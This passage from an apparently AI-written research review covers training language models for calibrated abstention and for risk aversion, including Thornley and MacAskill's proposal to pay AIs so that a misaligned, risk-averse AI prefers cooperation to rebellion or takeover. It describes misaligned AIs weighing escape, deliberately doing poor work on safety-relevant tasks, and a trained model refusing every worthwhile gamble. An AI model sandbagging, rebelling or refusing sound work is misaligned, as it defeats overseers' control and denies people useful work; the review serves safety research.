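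A selector, a separately trained copy of the model that judges whether to release an answer, worked better. On TriviaQA, the model answered 30.9% of questions with the selector, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. With an external threshold like Moon's, it answered 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The selector was evidently better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a gain in skill rather than a change in caution. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, it still scored lower than always abstaining would have.

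Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, rewarded models for calibration as well as correctness. Their models answered questions with the help of supplied documents. The reward for an answer was

reward = ±1 − 0.5 × (confidence − correctness)²

where the first term is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, correctness is 1 or 0, and confidence is the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets about −1.41, and one given with 20% confidence gets −1.02. A right answer gets about 0.995 at 90% confidence and 0.68 at 20%.

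The reward for abstaining depended on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. Abstaining earned about +0.44 if one attempt was right and five were wrong, and about -0.44 if five were right and one was wrong. This discourages a model from declining questions it can usually answer.

Across two models and three sets of questions, the method reduced average calibration error by 30.8% and increased the accuracy of the answers the models chose to give. However, a model can improve that accuracy just by declining harder questions. The study had four measures, but none of them tested how many questions the models would get right if they had to answer. The results therefore support a change in calibration, but don't establish whether competence stayed the same.

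It may be easier to train a model for one level of caution than to make the level adjustable. Moon cites work by Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) in which a single model that received the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an external threshold when penalties were high.

### How ordinary training shifts confidence

Developers may change a model's confidence without trying to. *Why language models hallucinate* explains that initial training on text tends to produce calibrated probabilities, because a model that was consistently too sure could reduce its training error by being less sure. Later stages of training have different goals and may not preserve this calibration.

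Moon measured the change directly with 500 multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence here is average confidence minus accuracy. The table compares each model before and after training on preferences between replies.

| Model | Change in overconfidence | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | +7.8 points | −0.015 |
| OLMo 2 | +13.5 points | −0.008 |
| Tulu 3 | +6.4 points | −0.016 |
| SmolLM3 | +9.4 points | +0.007 |

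Average accuracy fell by 0.5 points, which is within the range of chance. The models became surer of their choices without gaining or losing knowledge, and their confidence remained about as useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Flattening all of a model's probabilities by a single fitted amount removed almost all the added calibration error. This is good evidence that the overall level of confidence can change independently of competence, although nobody was trying to change it.

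The same training did not make the models more reckless when they could abstain. Their scores under a stated threshold of 0.75 improved in all four cases, though they stayed below zero. So a model that becomes more confident on multiple-choice questions won't necessarily answer more questions it should decline.

### Released models that guess at different rates

Users can already choose between models that abstain at very different rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the first paper by Kalai and colleagues, compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, at 24% against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%.

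Similar accuracy does not show that the models are equally competent, because the newer one might have answered some of the questions it declined correctly if it had tried. Kalai and colleagues tested this by running GPT-5-mini and o4-mini with and without an instruction never to abstain.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
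| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, ordinary prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models had to answer, they were within two points of each other in accuracy, so almost all the difference in their error rates came from how often they answered. GPT-5-mini also tended to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. The instruction made it answer about 62 more questions per hundred, but it got only about six more right. Roughly 9% of the additional answers were therefore right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave under the ordinary prompt.

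More recent models also differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures this with the "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. In November 2026, the firm's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

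The share of wrong answers a user sees depends on a model's accuracy as well as its guessing rate. At a guessing rate of 59%, a model that gets 67% of all questions right will get 19% wrong, while one that gets 40% right will get 35% wrong. A highly accurate model can still guess often. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an overall score of 43. That score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have got about 24% of the questions wrong. It therefore guessed on nearly three quarters of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The lowest guessing rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

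Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, the ones that model failed. Declining may be easier for a model that knows nothing about a subject than for one that knows a little and has to judge whether its knowledge is enough. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori, which a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline.

The four rates also don't show that a developer could lower GPT-6.2 Astra's rate from 59% to Gemini 4 Argon's 4% without losing accuracy. The models differ in their training data, their training methods and how much they reasoned during the test, and any of these could affect both knowledge and guessing. Instructing each model never to abstain would show how much they differ in competence, as it did for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Showing that caution is adjustable would also require testing the same model at several thresholds.

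## Training language models to be risk-averse

An answer threshold makes a model careful about being wrong. In June 2026, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argued in *Risk-Averse AIs* that AI companies should train a different kind of caution, about the money, computing power and other resources that an AI controls. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the paper. Two groups have since tried to train this caution into existing language models, and both checked whether the models lost general knowledge.

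### Paying an AI not to rebel

Thornley and MacAskill worry about misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Their example is an AI that wants to make paperclips. Its developers would modify it or shut it down if they discovered this goal, so it has little to lose by trying to escape human control. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money largely as they like, so that a misaligned AI would have something to lose.

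Payment would do little to restrain a risk-neutral AI. If it thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would give up the attempt only in exchange for at least half the universe. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would settle for a small payment it was more likely to get. Such a payment would work whatever the AI wanted the resources for, so Thornley and MacAskill see risk aversion as an extra line of defence in case developers fail to give an AI good goals.

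The aim here is to make the AI cautious about what it stands to gain or lose, whereas the risk-conditioned fine-tuning of Liu and colleagues made a model careful about its worst replies.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

Thornley and MacAskill recommend a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars. The coefficient α is the setting, and a higher α means more caution. Utility is 0 at zero wealth and approaches 1 as wealth grows, but never reaches it. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is

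certainty equivalent = −(1/α) × ln(average of e^(−αX))

If α is 0.01 and a coin flip pays $100 or nothing, the term e^(−αX) is 0.368 for a win and 1 for a loss, so its average is 0.684. The natural logarithm of 0.684 is −0.38, and multiplying by −100 gives $38. The AI would therefore prefer the coin flip to a sure $37 but not to a sure $39.

The table shows what a coin flip for various prizes is worth at three values of α.

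| Prize | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.99 | $4.88 | $3.80 |
| $100 | $48.75 | $37.99 | $6.93 |
| $1,000 | $379.89 | $69.31 | $6.93 |
| $1 million | $693.15 | $69.31 | $6.93 |

The AI is close to risk-neutral for small prizes. Once a prize is large enough that its utility is almost 1, making it larger adds almost nothing to the value of the coin flip, and only the chance of getting nothing matters. At α = 0.01, the AI would choose a sure $70 over a coin flip between nothing and any prize, however large.

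CARA is also more practical for training because existing wealth multiplies every term in the average by the same factor, so it can't change which option is better. This isn't true of the square-root utility function from the first section. An agent with that function and no savings values the $100 coin flip at $25, but with $10,000 in the bank it values the flip at $49.94. To reward the right choice, a developer would have to know how much the agent already had and what it expected to receive later, neither of which affects the right choice under CARA.

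The price of cooperation follows from the formula. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that there is a 51% chance its developers will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. Success is worth a utility of almost 1, so the AI cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

This holds once x exceeds about $393. If the AI discounts future money by 10% a year, a lump sum of that size is equivalent to a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. If the AI were 90% sure of getting paid, $81 would be enough. But if it thought success was more likely than payment, no sum would work, so the scheme would fail with an AI that was nearly certain of success.

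The value of α does not have to be set precisely. At α = 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about $1,000 gambles, but a payment of about $3.9 million would still prevent the rebellion. If α is too high, however, the AI can prefer a small, likely gain from stealing to a much larger but less likely payment. Thornley and MacAskill compare a 51% chance of a $394 payment with a 99% chance of stealing $10. At α = 0.01, the AI prefers the payment by a wide margin. At α = 0.1, it steals, because its average utility is 0.63 for stealing and 0.51 for cooperating.

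### Whether a cautious AI would still be useful

A company might want an AI to take sensible risks with the company's money. Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI can be cautious about its own resources without being cautious about anyone else's. Most hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, and funds design bonuses to get traders to take more risk with the fund's money.

A simple pay scheme shows how this could work. Suppose a developer scores the AI's work from 0 to just under 1 and pays it

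payment = −100 × ln(1 − score)

A score of 0.5 earns $69, and a score of 0.9 earns $230. If α is 0.01, the curve of the payment formula exactly cancels that of the utility function, so the AI's utility equals its score. It therefore prefers an even chance of scoring 0.9 or 0, which averages 0.45, to a certain score of 0.4. It behaves as if risk-neutral about the quality of its work, although its attitude to money hasn't changed. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying AIs in a similar way during ordinary reinforcement learning, so that the same training would build both skill and risk aversion.

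They also consider whether the AI would lose interest in extra pay as it got richer. They reply that its utility function describes only how it chooses between gambles, not how hard it will work for a dollar. This is mathematically correct, but rich people often work less because they value their leisure, so the reply assumes that developers can keep AIs from coming to dislike effort.

Risk aversion might even make a misaligned AI more useful. Such an AI may deliberately do poor work on tasks that would make a rebellion harder. If doing a task properly lowered the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while a risk-averse AI with α = 0.01 would accept about $2.

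Critics object that paying an AI can only get developers work as good as they can measure. AI alignment research is the most troubling case, because a plan for making AIs safe may look sound and still be wrong. Thornley and MacAskill's main reply is that developers can promise to pay later, once they can judge the work. The $393 in the earlier example would rise to $633 if the AI had to wait five years. Developers could also audit parts of the work in depth, have another AI criticise it, or keep the AI uncertain about how well they can check it.

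The reply depends on a condition that Thornley and MacAskill state. The AI must think that good work is more likely to earn payment than bad work is to lead to either a successful rebellion or payment. Suppose it expects good work to earn payment 51% of the time, and expects bad work to have a 30% chance of leading to a takeover and, if that fails, a 30% chance of passing as good. The combined chance for bad work is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, which is also 51%, so no payment could make good work the better choice. Deferring the payment therefore helps only if people will be better at judging the work later. The objection is much weaker for a well-aligned AI, since it would do good work for its own reasons.

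Caution could also affect how an AI does its task through the AI's other goals. An AI that aims to promote human welfare and is risk-averse about it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly increase the risk of disaster. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare. They think CARA better suits AIs that mainly aim to follow instructions within set limits.

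### From $100 prizes to astronomical stakes

Developers can train an AI on gambles for small sums, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world, so the caution it learns from the small gambles has to carry over to that case. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of transfer.

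In each question, the model plays an artificial agent with its own bank account and chooses between gambles. The "Cooperate" option is the best one for an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and α = 0.01, while the "Rebel" option has a higher average payoff. Training uses prizes of up to $100, and the hardest test questions use prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Those prompts explain that the sums stand for quantities of resources, because models otherwise respond, correctly, that such figures far exceed the world economy.

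Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in several ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on 1,000 worked answers that calculated the CARA choice.
- Tie training did the same, but in 300 of the questions two or more options were exactly tied for best.
- Direct preference optimization used 600 pairs of answers and trained the model to favour the CARA answer over the risk-neutral one.
- Activation steering worked as in the earlier experiments on risk and personality.

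At astronomical stakes, the untrained model chose the safe option about 2% of the time. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) similarly reports that the same model is close to risk-neutral at every stake tested. The rate of safe choices rose to about 70% with supervised fine-tuning or tie training, 52% with preference optimization and 39% with steering. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. According to an abstract for a workshop version of their paper, training did not significantly lower scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

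This is a large change from very little training data, and it extends far beyond the prizes in that data. But Zhang and colleagues say the caution is too inconsistent to be a reliable failsafe. A failsafe has to work nearly every time, and the best models still picked the risky option in about 30% of cases. If an AI had ten independent opportunities to rebel and took each with a probability of 30%, it would pass up all ten less than 3% of the time, though real opportunities would not be independent.

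Recognising the right reasoning was much easier than producing it. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model, which ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. Such a model might help developers train a more consistent agent.

The results also depend heavily on the model. In September 2026, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues repeated three of the methods on four newer Qwen and Gemma models (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*). The table shows how often each model chose the safe option at astronomical stakes.

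| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Tie training | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41% | 69% | 46% | 41% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 12% | 12% | 39% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4% | 63% | 58% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 34% | 87% | 4% |

Tie training worked best of the three methods on Gemma-4-31B but barely affected Qwen3.8-27B. Preference optimization worked best on Qwen3.8-27B but did almost nothing for either Gemma model. Each figure comes from a single training run and about 200 questions, so some of the variation may be chance, but the differences are too large to be due to chance alone. A developer would have to test each method on each new model.

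### Writing caution into a model's character

Dhoot and colleagues' own method starts with a description of the model's character, which they call a constitution. It is written in the first person, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The constitution describes a model that values extra money and computing power less the more it has, gives the CARA formula with α set to 0.01, and includes an instruction to write out the calculation before choosing.

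A developer could simply put the constitution in the prompt, but its effect would end when the prompt was removed. Dhoot and colleagues instead used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The student and the teacher began as copies of the same model, and only the teacher saw the constitution. The student answered open-ended questions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. For each token the student wrote, the training signal was

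signal = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a word a probability of 20% and the teacher would have given it 40%, the signal is +0.69 and the word becomes more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the signal is −0.69 and the word becomes less likely. After 500 rounds, the student should answer as though the constitution were in its prompt. The training questions contained no menus of gambles with stated probabilities, so every benchmark question tested whether the training transferred to a new kind of question.

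Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve versions of the constitution. Some described what the model is like, and others gave procedures for it to follow in certain situations. With Gemma-4-31B, the descriptions produced safe choices 80% of the time on average, and the procedures 57%. Adding worked examples often reduced the effect. The amount of training mattered more than the wording or the examples. The Gemma models hardly changed over the first few million tokens, then quite suddenly became much more cautious.

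### Where the caution transferred

The table shows the results for the constitution that worked best in each model. Each cell gives the share of choices that were right for a CARA agent, before and after training. The first row averages the results from three sets of questions about money at medium, high and astronomical stakes.

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
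| The AI's own money | 44% → 54% | 19% → 39% | 10% → 86% | 14% → 91% |
| GPU hours | 37% → 54% | 29% → 43% | 19% → 75% | 23% → 81% |
| Lives saved | 39% → 33% | 28% → 28% | 16% → 32% | 15% → 15% |
| A user's money | 45% → 55% | 32% → 40% | 23% → 57% | 21% → 26% |
| Acting through a tool | 73% → 97% | 57% → 100% | 33% → 90% | 36% → 100% |
| Accepting good gambles | 100% → 97% | 100% → 98% | 100% → 59% | 100% → 0% |

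On questions about money, the Gemma students did about as well as their teachers, which made the right choice 87% and 88% of the time. The Qwen students did much worse than their teachers, which scored 85% and 86%. Caution also transferred well to questions about GPU hours, a measure of computing time, in the Gemma models, but less well in the Qwen models.

Both Qwen students did better on the tool tests, making nearly perfect choices when they had to commit to a plan by calling a piece of software instead of picking from a menu. One possible reason is that the menu questions came with instructions to think briefly and return only the chosen label, while the tool tests did not. Without those instructions, the Qwen students wrote long replies, typically about 3,900 and 2,500 tokens on a budget-splitting task. They may have learned to do the calculation only by writing it out. The training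 also adjusted fewer of the attention layers in the Qwen models, which could have limited what they learned.

It is less clear how far the caution should transfer to decisions about lives and other people's money. Under the constitution, the caution applies to the AI's own assets, and the model should follow a user's preferences about the user's money. But the benchmark counts the cautious choice as correct in both cases. Gemma-4-12B became more cautious with everything. Gemma-4-31B became far more careful with its own money and computing time but hardly changed how it treated a user's money. This result may be closer to what Thornley and MacAskill want than a higher score would be.

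The last row of the table shows a test for too much caution. A CARA agent would accept the gambles in this test, though an agent with α at 0.1 would decline them. All four untrained models accepted every gamble, while the trained Gemma-4-31B accepted none. When it had to split a budget between a safe option and a gamble, it never put anything into the gamble, and its replies were usually two tokens long. Its teacher had accepted all the good gambles, so the student had learned to avoid risk without learning to work out which risks were worth taking.

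This makes the model's perfect score with tools much less impressive, because a model that always plays safe would also do well on those questions. Tie training worked better on the same model, which then made the right choice in 99% of the tool tests and still accepted every good gamble. The two Qwen students also did well on both.

Questions about very large sums can't detect this kind of error. In one of them, the first option has a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise wins $28,000, for an average payoff of about $14,000. The second has a 22% chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise wins $890,000, for an average of about $679,000. A CARA agent with α at 0.01 takes the first, because the possible loss outweighs everything else. Agents with α a hundred times smaller or ten times larger would make the same choice. A high score on such questions therefore shows that a model is cautious,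 but gives little indication of how cautious it is.

### What else changed

Dhoot and colleagues also trained each model on constitutions for a risk-seeking character, a risk-neutral character and an unrelated character who looks after a small-town mineral museum. These versions make it possible to compare risk attitudes in the same model. The table shows the results for Gemma-4-31B, using the risk-averse version whose constitution most closely matches the risk-seeking and risk-neutral ones.

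| Constitution | Safe choices about money | Agrees with risk-averse statements | Prefers immediate reward | "Wealth-seeking" score | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14% | 51% | 7% | 81% | 91.0% |
| Risk-seeking | 3% | 3% | 3% | 27% | 90.2% |
| Risk-neutral | 11% | 49% | 4% | 66% | 90.5% |
| Risk-averse | 67% | 97% | 16% | 77% | 90.5% |
| Museum keeper | 19% | 67% | 6% | 93% | 90.0% |

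The model's stated attitude to risk moved across almost the whole range, while its MMLU-Redux score stayed within a point of its starting value. For all four models, the average score of the risk-averse versions stayed within 1.5 points of the untrained model's. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average rose in three models and fell from 42% to 39% in Qwen3.5-9B. The largest rise, from 28% to 44% in Gemma-4-12B, probably came from better answer formatting, because the control constitutions raised the score by a similar amount.

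These results are good evidence that the models kept their factual knowledge. But both tests limited answers to 32 tokens, so they could miss damage to longer work, as such tests can with persona steering. A long task with real risks, such as managing a budget for a month, would better test whether a cautious agent can still do its job.

Other preferences also changed, most clearly toward taking a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Averaged over the twelve constitutions, this preference rose by 13 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B, 39 in Qwen3.8-27B, 19 in Gemma-4-12B and 18 in Gemma-4-31B. The museum keeper's constitution raised it by 7, 20 and 4 points in the first three models and slightly lowered it in Gemma-4-31B. About half of the change in the Qwen models may therefore come from training on any character, while most of the change in the Gemma models seems to come from the caution.

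CARA itself gives an agent no reason to prefer earlier rewards, but a model may associate risk aversion with impatience because people often treat later rewards as less certain and the constitution praises modest, reliable pay. The change also matters for the plan to pay AIs later for work that is hard to judge. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the AI in the earlier example would want $633 after five years. At 50% a year, it would want almost $3,000. That is still cheap, but a sufficiently impatient AI might not respond to deferred pay at all.

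The scores for seeking wealth and power are harder to interpret. The risk-seeking constitution includes the phrase "no such thing as enough", yet it appears to have cut Gemma-4-31B's wealth-seeking from 81% to 27%, while a character who cares about minerals and honest labels raised it to 93%. Power-seeking scores followed the same pattern. These results would make sense if the scoring were reversed, with high scores for turning down wealth or power. Dhoot and colleagues conclude that risk-averse training changed power-seeking only modestly, which would hold whichever way the scoring runs, but the direction of the change is in doubt.

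Conversely, training for other traits can change a model's attitude to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the later stages of training change models' risk profiles. Developers may therefore have to measure risk attitude again after each round of training, even one that wasn't aimed at risk.

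The added caution that Ouyang and colleagues found persisted under prompts meant to counteract it, and it affected the models' economic forecasts. A forecast should depend on what a model knows, not on its attitude to risk. If caution makes forecasts gloomier, it has changed the quality of the model's work as well as its preferences, and a test like MMLU-Redux would not detect that. So far, researchers have shown that they can make a model much more risk-averse without lowering its scores on general tests, but not that they can do so without affecting its judgement and other preferences.

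## Whether a model's risk attitude stays the same across tasks

Every setting for caution described so far acts on a model that already has some attitude to risk. If that attitude changes with the task or the wording, a developer who adjusts the setting can't be sure how cautious the model will end up. Two studies from July 2026 measured the risk attitudes of models that had received no special training in caution, and their findings seem to conflict. One found that attitudes changed with the wording of the question, while the other found that most models kept the same rank relative to each other across three very different tasks.

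### Risk aversion in a choice of portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected yearly return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. A language model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities, so the researchers could read directly how strongly the seven open models favoured one letter over the other. They asked the five private models each question 20 times and counted the answers.

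They then fitted a formula to each model's choices:

value of a portfolio = return − β × (return² + standard deviation²)

Here β measures risk aversion, and a model with β = 0 would choose by return alone. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose portfolio A has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. At Qwen's β, A is worth 4.6 and B is worth 6.9, so Qwen should choose B. At Ministral's β, A is worth 3.6 and B is worth −1.4, so Ministral should choose A.

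Every model preferred a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk, and preferences were rarely circular. But β was unstable. Buchanan and Foster repeated the test on the open models with two other wordings, a compact list and a neutral paraphrase. The table shows β multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Neutral paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
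| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

When the question was rewritten as a compact list, Gemma 4's risk aversion hardly changed, but Ministral lost more than half of its risk aversion and Llama 3.1 8B lost almost all of it. Letting models reason before answering also changed the estimates, but not in a consistent direction. Ministral's fell from 11.4 to 6.5, while Gemma 2's rose from 7.9 to 9.7.

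### Irrelevant alternatives

Economists usually expect a stable preference to satisfy a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a model chooses portfolio A 75% of the time and portfolio B 25% of the time, so the odds are 3 to 1. Now add portfolio C, which has a return of 4% and a standard deviation of 35%. C is worse than both A and B in return and in risk, so adding it should not change the odds between them. If the model now chooses A 72% of the time, B 24% and C 4%, the odds between A and B are still 3 to 1 and the condition holds. If it chooses A and B 48% of the time each, it violates the condition.

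Buchanan and Foster score this with an index:

index = 2 / (1 + the factor by which the odds changed)

In the second case the odds changed from 3:1 to 1:1, a factor of 3, so the index is 0.5. A perfect score is 1. The twelve models' average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, equivalent to a fifteenfold change in the odds, to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to a 17% change.

These scores exaggerate the differences between models. Doubling all of a model's internal scores would square the factor by which its odds change, so the index gives worse ratings to models with strong preferences. Gemma 4 had the strongest preferences of the twelve and Llama 3.1 8B the weakest. A large change in the odds may also have little effect on the choice. A model that favours A by 1,000 to 1 will still nearly always pick A if the odds fall to 65 to 1.

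The order of the options had a similar effect. When one portfolio was better in both respects, the open models always chose it, whichever letter it had. When the researchers made two portfolios about equally attractive, the models chose the same position before and after the portfolios swapped places 42% of the time. Irrelevant details therefore matter most in close decisions, which are also the ones that a small adjustment to a risk setting would affect.

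Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two risk attitudes. On portfolios not seen in training, the version with a cautious target β of 0.0045 had a β of 0.00456, and the version with a nearly risk-neutral target of 0.0001 had a β of 0.000087. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets are within the 95% confidence intervals. By their standard errors, both are just outside, but the misses are small. The training penalised the model for favouring a position or reacting to a useless third option. As a result, both versions treated identical portfolios almost equally. Their scores for irrelevant alternatives were 0.80 for the cautious version and 0.95 for the nearly neutral one, compared with 0.92 before training.

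This adjustment is more precise than the one produced by the training on gambles described in the previous section, but it covers only portfolio choices. The researchers didn't test the trained models' general competence or whether the new attitude carried over to other decisions.

### Drones, patients and investments

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six larger models in three tasks. In one, the model steered a drone past obstacles in unpredictable wind. In another, it monitored a patient's vital signs and decided how urgently the patient needed care. In the third, it divided money among three assets with low, medium and high volatility.

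A model may act boldly because it likes risk or because it hasn't noticed the danger. To separate these causes, Sun and colleagues had each model rate the danger from 0 to 100 and sorted its decisions into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the most aggressive. They then fitted a curve showing the average decision at each level of perceived danger. The curve has two properties:

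- Risk bias is its average height over all levels of danger. A higher figure means a bolder model.
- Risk sensitivity is how strongly decisions respond as perceived danger rises.

If a model's decisions fall steadily from 5 when it detects no danger to 1 when it detects extreme danger, its risk bias is 3. A model whose decisions are always in category 3 has the same bias but no sensitivity to danger. Calling both models "moderate" would hide this difference, which matters a great deal in an emergency.

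The table ranks the models by risk bias in each task, with 1 the most cautious.

| Model | Patient | Investment | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Five models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. Sun and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 1.00 for these models, which means the rankings agree perfectly. That figure excludes Grok 4, which was the boldest model in the drone-piloting task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, W is about 0.62, compared with an average of 0.33 for three random rankings.

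Leaving out the model that doesn't fit makes the rankings look more consistent, but it doesn't explain why the others agree. If all the rankings were random, the chance that removing one of the six models would leave the other five in the same order in all three rankings would be at most 1 in 2,400. But ranks don't show how far apart the models were, and Sun and colleagues found that the models spanned only a narrow part of the range of 100 human participants.

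The models' ranking by risk sensitivity changed across the tasks. A developer who measures a model's caution with investments may therefore learn roughly how cautious it is in medicine compared with other models, but not how sharply it will react when a patient gets worse.

The drone task is the least convincing of the three. The model rated the danger only after the flight, so the rating can't be the belief that guided its moves. Sun and colleagues also counted vertical moves as a sign of caution, although the wind pushed the drone horizontally. A model might make many vertical moves because it was careful or because it was bad at navigating the obstacles, so the measure may mix risk attitude with competence.

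### Whether the two studies conflict

Both results could be true. If a new wording raised every model's β by the same amount, each model would choose differently but the models' ranking by β would stay the same. Buchanan and Foster changed the wording within one task, whereas Sun and colleagues changed the task and did not test other wordings.

That explains only part of the difference, because the new wordings in the portfolio study also changed the models' order. Kendall's W for the seven models in the first table is about 0.48. It rises to about 0.71 without Llama 3.1 8B, the most erratic model, so even then the models changed places more than Sun and colleagues' five did.

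The choice of models may account for much of the rest. The two studies have no models in common, and the test of different wordings covered only open models that answered with one letter. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* gave fifteen OpenAI models the same gamble in several formats and found that larger and newer models generally varied less. It also measured four leading models' certainty equivalents for a 50% chance of 20 tokens, a made-up currency. Reversing the order of the options made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6, but moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by almost a whole token. Showing all the sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by about 1.5. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than the others, but its figures measure variation, so they mean the opposite.)

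Repeating Sun and colleagues' three tasks with several wordings would answer the question better than either study alone. Until then, a model's rank in caution relative to other models is safer to rely on than its exact level. The rank is enough for choosing the most cautious of several models, but not for setting β to a particular value, which requires the level to stay constant.

### What models say about themselves

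Asking a model how much risk it likes to take would be an easy way to check a setting. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such answers predict behaviour. Twelve models answered standard questionnaires about personality and self-control, then did text versions of psychological tasks. In one task, the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them.

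About 24% of the links between a questionnaire score and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists would expect from people, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, at 82%. Telling models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as much more agreeable, but hardly changed how often they gave in to a user's opinion. An instruction to be cautious could likewise change a model's description of itself more than its decisions. But these questionnaires were not about risk, so they were a weak test of whether a model can report its own attitude to risk.

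Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models in three ways. The models filled in surveys about taking risks, chose between gambles and sure payments, and advised people on real dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. Another language model compared pairs of replies and judged which was riskier. The main analysis included only models that were competent enough to do the tasks and gave reasonably consistent answers.

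The surveys predicted how risky a model's advice was, but the gambles did not. This fits Han and colleagues' results better than it seems. Surveys and requests for advice both prompt a model to express a character in words, while a gamble with stated odds prompts it to calculate. A model that calculates the average payoff of every gamble might still give timid advice about changing jobs.

A survey can therefore help predict a chatbot's advice, but Fish and colleagues didn't test whether it predicts what an agent does with money or files. Most of the experiments that trained or steered a model's risk attitude relied on choices between gambles, which may be a poor guide to the advice the same model gives.

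### The same gap in people

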